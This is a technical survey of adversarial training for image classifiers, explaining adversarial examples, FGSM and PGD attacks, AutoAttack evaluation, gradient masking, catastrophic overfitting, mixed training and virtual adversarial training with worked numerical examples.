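# Adversarial training for robust classification: virtual adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing, ATDA and TRADES compared

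## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. The problem became widely known in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that for every image they tried, they could find a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. They named these altered images adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

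A natural defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Four methods published between 2015 and 2019 go further: virtual adversarial training (VAT), adversarial logit pairing (ALP), adversarial training with domain adaptation (ATDA) and TRADES. Each adds a term to the training objective, called a consistency regulariser, that rewards agreement between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Comparing the four methods requires careful measurement, because better attacks soon defeated many defences that had looked strong when published.

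### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for a small colour photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, cat and dog, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Only the gap between the logits affects the probabilities, so logits of 7.2 and 5 give the same result.

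Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where x is the input and y is its correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.90 for a picture of a cat, the loss is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11. If altering the picture lowers that probability to 0.50, the loss rises to about 0.69.

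Cross-entropy needs a label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not, since it compares two sets of probabilities with each other:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence is zero only when p and q agree, and it is not symmetric. With p = (0.90, 0.10) for the original picture and q = (0.50, 0.50) for the altered one, KL(p‖q) is 0.37 and KL(q‖p) is 0.51, so a method that uses KL divergence has to specify a direction.

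### Why small changes add up

The simplest explanation of adversarial examples needs no neural network at all. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the classifier computes a single linear score w·x, equal to the cat logit minus the dog logit, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε. The most damaging move is to lower every pixel value with a positive weight and raise every one with a negative weight. If there are n pixel values and the average weight has size m, the score falls by ε·m·n. Take 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.02 and ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file:

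(8/255) × 0.02 × 3,072 ≈ 1.9

Changing a single pixel value lowers the cat score by only about 0.0006, but many values change, and each change lowers the score. Together they reduce a cat picture's score from 2.2 to about 0.3, and its probability of being a cat from 0.90 to 0.57. Any cat picture whose probability started below about 0.87 is now classified as a dog.

Random noise has far less effect. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, about 0.035. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left a classifier with 51% accuracy, while tailored changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the linear method to a truly linear model, a logistic regression that tells 3s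 from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear across the whole range of allowed changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) splits a network into pieces on which it is exactly linear, and found many such pieces between a clean image and its adversarial version. This contradicts a literal reading of the linear account, but the sum above still roughly explains why a large number of inputs helps the attacker.

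### Budgets, attackers and test sets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals.

The capability is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm no single pixel value may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once:

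max_i |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε

Under the L2 norm the limit applies to the overall length of the change, so the attacker may spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly:

√(Σ_i (x'_i − x_i)²) ≤ ε

The two scales are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 change of 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 common in L2 tests on images of that size. A perturbed example, x', is an input altered within the budget to mislead the model, and the clean example, x, is the unaltered input. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not stay within any such norm limit, but they argue for using one because a model that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

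A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either query the model and work from its outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that examples that fool the substitute also fool the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds failures that a single untargeted run misses.

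Five image datasets serve as test sets for most of this work. The L∞ budgets are the main ones Croce and Hein (2020) used to test about fifty published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels, ten classes; ε = 0.3, which is tolerable because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink.
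- SVHN: house-number digits from street photographs, 32 × 32 in colour, ten classes (not among Croce and Hein's tests).
- CIFAR-10: 32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle; ε = 8/255.
- CIFAR-100: the same format with a hundred classes; ε = 8/255.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs in a thousand classes; ε = 4/255.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

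### FGSM, PGD and the min-max objective

With a linear score the attacker can read the best change off the weights. With a deep network the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and follows that instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of full size:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For a linear score this is the exact worst case. For a network it is a guess that the slope at x holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) checks the slope again as it goes:

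xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. PGD-20 takes twenty steps.

The attack's strength depends on its step size, number of steps and restarts. If the step size α is too small, the search never reaches the edge of the budget, and if it is too large, the search jumps over the high points of the loss. A common choice is α = ε/4, which takes the search from the centre to the edge in four steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still used it with PGD-20 on small pictures of clothing. More steps let the search follow a curved loss surface, but Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levelled off after a few iterations, so a large step count alone does not make an attack strong. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number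 of steps to check that the attack does no better. Random restarts begin the search from different points within the budget, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much attack settings change the measured accuracy of the same network. Its robust MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under forty PGD steps, and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts. Its CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

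Both networks came out of the training objective for which the paper is best known:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack: find the change δ within the budget that makes the loss on this image as large as possible. The outer minimum is training: find the weights for which that worst loss, averaged over the data, is as small as possible. In practice each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights and then updates the weights on the resulting perturbed examples. (Mixing clean examples back in is a separate choice.)

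A low value of this objective would guarantee that no allowed change does much harm only if the inner search found the true maximum, and PGD is not guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD experimentally by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients of the loss would do much better.

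### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Strictly, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly at every point within the budget. At ε = 8/255, each stored pixel value can stay the same or change by up to eight steps in either direction, which makes 17 settings. A single CIFAR-10 image therefore has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to test. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Some of these images may have perturbed examples that the attack missed, so the 45.8% above means that the network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

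A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which is feasible mainly for networks designed to allow one. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey, a proof guarantees 93.32% robust accuracy, close to the 93.96% accuracy measured under their attacks. Most models have no such proof, so it is unknown how far their accuracy under attack exceeds their true robust accuracy.

The usual reason for a large gap is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but gradient attacks fail to find them because the loss surface has misleading gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and bypassed them with a substitute network. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of a vulnerable network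 whose input pixels are each rounded to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the predictions, but it is a step function, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD therefore fail, even though the network is as vulnerable as before.

Large logits can also mask gradients, though less visibly. Multiplying the logits 2.2 and 0 by ten doesn't change the model's decision on any image, but it brings the cat probability so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero. Training alone can also cause masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that training against a one-step attack can produce a network on which that attack works poorly, even though damaging perturbed examples remain close to the original images.

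Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of gradient masking: FGSM beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. ALP and some TRADES models are also suspected of masking.

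### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to take the choice of settings away from whoever is testing the defence. It runs four attacks with fixed parameters:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts at 2ε and halves the step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
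- APGD-T runs the same search on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a target class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The different loss in APGD-T is a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its basic form is

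DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct. The DLR is −0.5. Multiply the logits by ten and it is still −0.5, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to about two billionths. Large logits therefore cannot hide the gradient of this loss.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the combination can be stronger than its best member. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 39.99% under APGD-CE, 32.34% under APGD-T, 79.28% under FAB-T and 20.44% under Square Attack. It was 18.50% under all four together, compared with the 52.4% reported in the model's original paper. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the strongest single attack, which is one of the symptoms described above. Across 49 models without random components,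 AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well on their own network.

AutoAttack became the basis of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the leaderboard's standard tool. It too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a new defence could end up fitted to its four attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models.

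Measured robustness also depends on shortcuts in the evaluation and on the software used. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. A faulty implementation can distort results much more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they come to the best result that any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, the same APGD attack scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another.

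## Training on clean and perturbed examples together

FGSM made adversarial training cheap. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples, but their attack ran a slow optimisation for every image, which ruled out extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh perturbed examples throughout training, always aimed at the network's current weights. Their objective is a weighted sum of two losses:

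α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x', y)

Here x' is the FGSM version of x, and both terms use the same label y. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α to 0.5 and tried no other value. With this α, a cat picture with a loss of 0.11 when clean and 0.69 when perturbed has a combined loss of 0.40.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" aimed to improve clean accuracy as well as robustness, and on MNIST its adversarial training improved both somewhat. The error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. The error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the FGSM error at 86% or more.

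Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the idea to ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with perturbed versions and left the other 16 clean. They also gave the perturbed images a weight of only 0.3:

(Σ_clean L(θ, x, y) + 0.3 · Σ_perturbed L(θ, x', y)) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

Half the images in each batch are clean, but they account for about 77% of the weight in the loss. Each perturbed image replaces its original, so no image appears in a batch in both forms. Kurakin and colleagues found the mixture important for batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the batch. They also drew ε at random for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

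Other researchers dropped the clean examples. *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018), which introduced the one-step method ATDA, traces this choice to work by Nøkland in 2015. The best-known version is the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, which trains only on PGD examples.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, went back to mixing but kept PGD as the attack. Their mixed-minibatch PGD (M-PGD), on which ALP builds, minimises

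E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x, y) ]

They report that this performed better than solving the min-max problem literally, and that the clean term helps to maintain clean accuracy.

### Why mixing departs from the min-max objective

The min-max objective already covers clean examples. The perturbation budget includes a change of zero, so the worst-case loss on an image is at least as large as its clean loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the clean loss. Adding a separate clean term gives no extra protection, but it can change which of two networks has the lower training loss.

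Suppose network A gives the cat picture a cat probability of 0.90 when clean and 0.45 under the worst allowed change. Network B gives it 0.67 and 0.55. A's losses are 0.11 and 0.80, and B's are 0.40 and 0.60. B is better under the min-max objective because its worst loss is lower. But the equally weighted mixture ranks A first, with an average loss of 0.45 against 0.50, even though A classifies the perturbed cat as a dog and B gets both versions right.

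A low mixed loss also guarantees less than an equally low worst-case loss. With two classes, the network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation within the budget if the worst-case loss is below 0.69. An equally weighted mixture of clean and worst-case loss must be below about 0.35 to guarantee this, because nearly all of the total could come from the perturbed example.

Neither guarantee holds if the attack misses the worst loss, and training on a one-step attack can itself bring that about.

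### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained one ImageNet network on FGSM examples and then tested it with FGSM. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images perturbed by 8/255. Because accuracy was higher on the perturbed images, FGSM was not finding the worst-case perturbations.

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In the linear cat-or-dog classifier, FGSM subtracts one fixed pattern, ε · sign(w), from every cat picture and adds it to every dog picture, so recognising the pattern is enough to identify the label. In a deep network the pattern varies from image to image, but they believe a one-step change is still simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack.

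Under their formal definition, a label is leaked if the network classifies an example correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when the attack did not. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 of 10,000 labels by this definition at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

For testing, the remedy is to replace the true label in FGSM with the label the network predicts. Training on examples made this way worked poorly. The resulting network scored 40% to 43% under ordinary FGSM, hardly better than the 37% to 41% of a network with no adversarial training. The reason is not obvious, since the two attacks are identical on every image the network already classifies correctly. Training on one-step attacks that target a wrong class, either a random one or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, worked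 much better. It gave 72% to 77%, with clean accuracy within half a point of the undefended network's.

Hiding the true label from the attack may not fully prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. In its measurements, the correlation between gradients turned slightly negative over a range of small ε, so a step that should have raised the loss lowered it. On this account, label leaking comes mainly from a distorted loss surface and does not require the network to decode anything.

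### Catastrophic overfitting

The least-likely-class attack avoided label leaking, but the network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on it still had little real robustness. At 16/255, it scored 73.9% under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Training on iterative examples did not help either. Kannan and colleagues attribute the later success of Mądry and colleagues partly to PGD's random starting point, which makes the attack stronger.

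One-step training remains attractive because it is much faster. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that training the same CIFAR-10 network took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and 7,000 with PGD. But in 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter found that one-step training can fail suddenly, which researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), and often within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy.

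Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, show how sharply this depends on the perturbation budget. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with FGSM for 30 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack at the training budget, averaging over three runs. At 4/255 the network scored 87.86% on clean images and 61.58% under attack. At 8/255 it scored 84.89% and 0.00%. Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. It also occurs on ImageNet, where at a budget of 6/255 an FGSM-trained network scored 48.55% on clean images and 0.08% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

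Wong and colleagues' remedy was to add random noise to the image before the FGSM step, but it is not dependable. In one set of Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 results, it reached 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 but 0% at 12/255. In another set, it scored 0% under PGD at 8/255. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so these must be different networks, and the outcome at 8/255 seems to depend on the details of training.

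Mehouachi and Jabari link the collapse to the shape of the gradient. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, including those with a gradient close to zero. If a few pixel values carry most of the gradient g, the FGSM step therefore points in a very different direction from the gradient. They measure this with a quantity borrowed from quantum mechanics, the participation ratio:

PR₁ = (Σ_i |g_i|)² / Σ_i g_i²

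On a CIFAR-10 image, PR₁ is 3,072 when the gradient has the same size at every pixel value, and 1 when the gradient is nonzero at only one. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/3,072). In the experiments, PR₁ dropped sharply as the collapse began.

The method therefore limits the training step in an Lp norm, with p between 2 and infinity. The step is proportional to the gradient at p = 2 and is the FGSM step at p = infinity. The method lowers p for images whose gradients are concentrated. At ε = 8/255, it gave 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, with almost no extra computation. The better step direction may not fully explain why the method works, because lowering p at a fixed ε also makes the perturbation smaller, and FGSM training didn't collapse at smaller budgets.

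Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. They took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and ran FGSM on it with other values of ε. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. The network had learned to classify correctly near the point where the training step always landed, but it misclassified images in a region between that point and the clean image. PGD finds this region because it takes small steps. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and it is consistent with what Kurakin and colleagues saw a decade earlier when they trained at a fixed ε.

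The warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the loss gradients with respect to the pixels at the attack's starting point and at the finished perturbed example. It stays high where the loss surface is nearly linear, because the two gradients point in similar directions, and falls as the surface curves. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825.

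The training method, SORA, uses similar information to set the step size for the next batch:

α* = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

The quantity v is a running average of how much of the original slope remains at the perturbed example, and it equals 1 when the gradient has not changed. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255 while v is above about 0.68 and shrinks to about 10/255 if v falls to 0.5. SORA then draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and α*, so that the perturbation doesn't keep landing in the same place.

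On CIFAR-10 the step size stayed at its maximum for nearly all of training, so adapting it made little difference. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. At 8/255, SORA reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack, while FGSM and two earlier remedies all scored below 2% under attack. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with the best settings from earlier work. They also tried tuning these methods, but found no settings that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss on other datasets.

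Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods with the same networks and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM scored 37.28% under AutoAttack rather than zero, probably because they kept the version of each network with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which would come from before any collapse. FGSM still scored well below LIET, which removes label information during training and reached 49.99% in about 2,600 seconds. The best PGD training, which also averages the network's weights over time, reached 50.49% in about 7,000 seconds. Some remedies were unstable even when networks were selected this way. ELLE averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

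### Mixed against fully perturbed training

Using PGD as the attack allows the two objectives to be compared without catastrophic overfitting. The choice of objective made little difference on MNIST, where M-PGD scored 98.5% on clean digits and 93.2% under forty PGD steps at ε = 0.3. Both scores were within 0.3 points of those of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained only on perturbed examples.

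CIFAR images are harder to classify, and the choice between the two losses involves a trade-off there. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) used the equally weighted mixture as a baseline for their own method, which addresses the trade-off by combining the weights of separately trained networks. They trained with ten PGD steps and tested at 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Each cell below gives the result for training on perturbed examples only, followed by the result for the equally weighted mixture.

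| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 → 87.34 | 48.29 → 44.51 | 44.37 → 40.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32 → 89.27 | 49.01 → 48.95 | 46.11 → 44.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 → 60.87 | 28.22 → 22.64 | 23.87 → 19.17 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74 → 63.75 | 29.07 → 26.11 | 25.64 → 22.98 |

Mixing raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in all four cases, as the example of networks A and B suggests, but the sizes of the gains and losses varied a lot. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network, ResNet-18, gained less than one point of clean accuracy and lost 4.7 points under AutoAttack, while the larger one, WRN-32-10, gained six points and lost 2.7. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy did not drop under PGD-20 but fell by 1.3 points under AutoAttack.

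On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues preferred the mixture, as did Kannan and colleagues. This need not conflict with the CIFAR results, because Kurakin and colleagues used one-step attacks, and M-PGD keeps a clean term to protect clean accuracy. Mixing also improved clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests. Training only on perturbed examples looks like the better default if robustness is the goal, while mixing is reasonable for someone willing to give up some robustness for clean accuracy.

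### What mixing leaves out

Both losses in the mixture compare the network's output with a label, so neither compares the output on x' with the output on x. Kannan and colleagues point out that the network therefore gets no information that x' is more similar to x than to any other example of the same class. Pairing each perturbed cat picture in a batch with the wrong original cat picture would leave the total loss unchanged.

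Cross-entropy can stay the same even when a perturbation changes the network's output. Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and frog, gives probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) for a clean cat picture and (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) for its perturbed version. The cross-entropy is 0.51 both times because it depends only on the probability of "cat". But the second most likely class has changed from dog to frog, and the KL divergence between the two outputs is 1.39.

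Rearranging the weighted sum, much as Wang and colleagues do, makes the gap easier to see:

L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · [ L(θ, x', y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

The term in brackets already penalises a difference between the clean and perturbed examples, but only a difference between two loss values. In the three-class example it is zero. A consistency regulariser replaces it with a difference between the outputs themselves:

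label loss + λ · D( f(x), f(x') )

Here f(x) is the network's output, either logits or probabilities. D is a measure of difference that is zero when the two outputs agree, such as the squared distance between logits or the KL divergence between probabilities. The weight λ sets how much disagreement adds to the loss.

The label loss is still necessary, because a network that gave the same output for every image would make D zero but be useless. D needs no label, so a method can also apply it to unlabelled images. In the general form, the label loss can cover clean examples, perturbed ones or both. The attack that chooses x' can maximise the label loss, as FGSM and PGD usually do, or it can maximise D directly.

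## Virtual adversarial training: smoothness without labels

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the KL divergence as D and searches for the perturbed example that maximizes D. Neither step needs a label, so VAT can also train on unlabelled images. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced VAT to reduce errors on clean test data. Most of the evidence for it concerns clean accuracy, and much less is known about its effect on robust accuracy.

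### The VAT loss

VAT assumes that a good classifier should be smooth, meaning that a small change to the input changes the output probabilities only slightly. Adversarial training encourages this around labelled images by comparing the output on x' with the correct label. VAT instead compares that output with the network's current prediction on x, which acts as a "virtual" label.

Write p(x; θ) for the probabilities that a network with weights θ assigns to an input x. VAT looks for the perturbation r that changes these probabilities most:

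r_vadv = argmax over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x; θ̂) ‖ p(x + r; θ̂) )

The size of the resulting change is the local distributional smoothness (LDS):

LDS(x, θ) = KL( p(x; θ̂) ‖ p(x + r_vadv; θ) )

θ̂ has the same values as the current weights θ, but training treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The name "local distributional smoothness" (LDS) is a little confusing, because a high LDS means the network is not smooth. The 2015 definition had a minus sign in front, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues dropped in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

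The full loss is

(average of −ln p_y over labelled images) + λ · (average of LDS over all images, labelled or not)

Virtual labels help even early in training, when they are often wrong. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the network's decision boundary cut through clusters of points, and LDS was high for points near the boundary. Reducing LDS pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the few labelled points then determined the labels of the points around them.

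A network can also get a low LDS by flattening its output everywhere, but Miyato and colleagues noted in 2015 that this kind of smoothness reduces accuracy.

LDS depends only on the function the network computes, not on the particular weights that produce it. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every output the same. This rescaling would change the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights a lot without affecting LDS.

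### Finding the most sensitive direction

FGSM computes its step from the gradient at the clean image, but the KL divergence that VAT maximizes has zero gradient there. If D(r) is the divergence between the outputs on x and x + r, then D(0) = 0 because the two outputs are identical. KL divergence is never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there is zero.

The next term in the Taylor expansion describes how D curves upwards from that minimum:

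D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Among perturbations of length ε, ½ rᵀHr is largest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, μ₁, so the maximum is about ½ε²μ₁.

Computing this eigenvector directly takes far too much computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, H is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries, and the time needed to find a matrix's eigenvectors grows with the cube of its width. VAT instead uses power iteration, which starts from a random vector d of length 1 and repeatedly replaces it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the top eigenvector more than any other part, so d gradually turns towards that eigenvector, unless it started exactly perpendicular to it.

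Power iteration needs only the product Hd, which the network's gradients can supply. For a tiny number ξ,

Hd ≈ ( ∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0) ) / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

The second gradient disappears because it is zero, as above. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth. One training update then runs as follows:

1. Compute the probabilities p(x; θ̂) and store them as a fixed target.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
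3. Compute the gradient g of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbation, at x + ξd, and set d = g/‖g‖. Do this K times.
4. Set r_vadv = εd.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the stored target and the output on x + r_vadv, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
6. Add λ times this gradient to the gradient of the label loss, and update the weights.

(The pseudocode in the 2017 paper omits the factor ε in step 4, though the equations include it.)

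Each VAT update needs K + 2 backpropagations (backward passes through the network to compute gradients): K to find the perturbation, one for the KL term and one for the label loss. With K = 1, an update takes about three times as much computation as in ordinary training. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs eleven backpropagations per update.

### A worked case

Logistic regression is simple enough to do all of this by hand. With two classes, the probability of "cat" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), and Miyato and colleagues derived the approximation

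LDS ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · ε² · ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε = 0.2, the approximation for an input with p = 0.5 is ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 × 25 = 0.125.

The Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, a matrix with rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). Suppose the random direction is d = (1, 0). Then Hd = (2.25, 3), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of w, so one iteration is enough. The perturbation is r = (0.12, 0.16), which raises the score w·x by 1 and the cat probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The exact KL divergence is 0.120, so the approximation is about 4% too high.

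One iteration always suffices here because H has only one nonzero eigenvalue. In a deep network, more directions can matter, but the number of classes limits how many. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, however many pixels the input has. Miyato and colleagues inferred from their experiments that the top eigenvalue was usually much larger than the second, but warned that other datasets and networks may need more iterations.

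The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, where the same w and ε give an LDS of only about 0.045. VAT therefore penalizes inputs near the decision boundary most, which is consistent with how it moved the boundary out of the clusters.

### Why the target stays fixed

Because the target is fixed, training reduces the KL divergence only by making the output on the perturbed image more like the clean prediction. If gradients flowed through the target, training could also reduce the divergence by making the clean prediction more like the perturbed one.

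Miyato and colleagues made this choice for empirical reasons. In 2015 they tried including the gradient of r_vadv with respect to the weights, but it was so unstable that the regularisation did not work well. Ignoring this gradient improved test accuracy, and also fixing the target improved it further.

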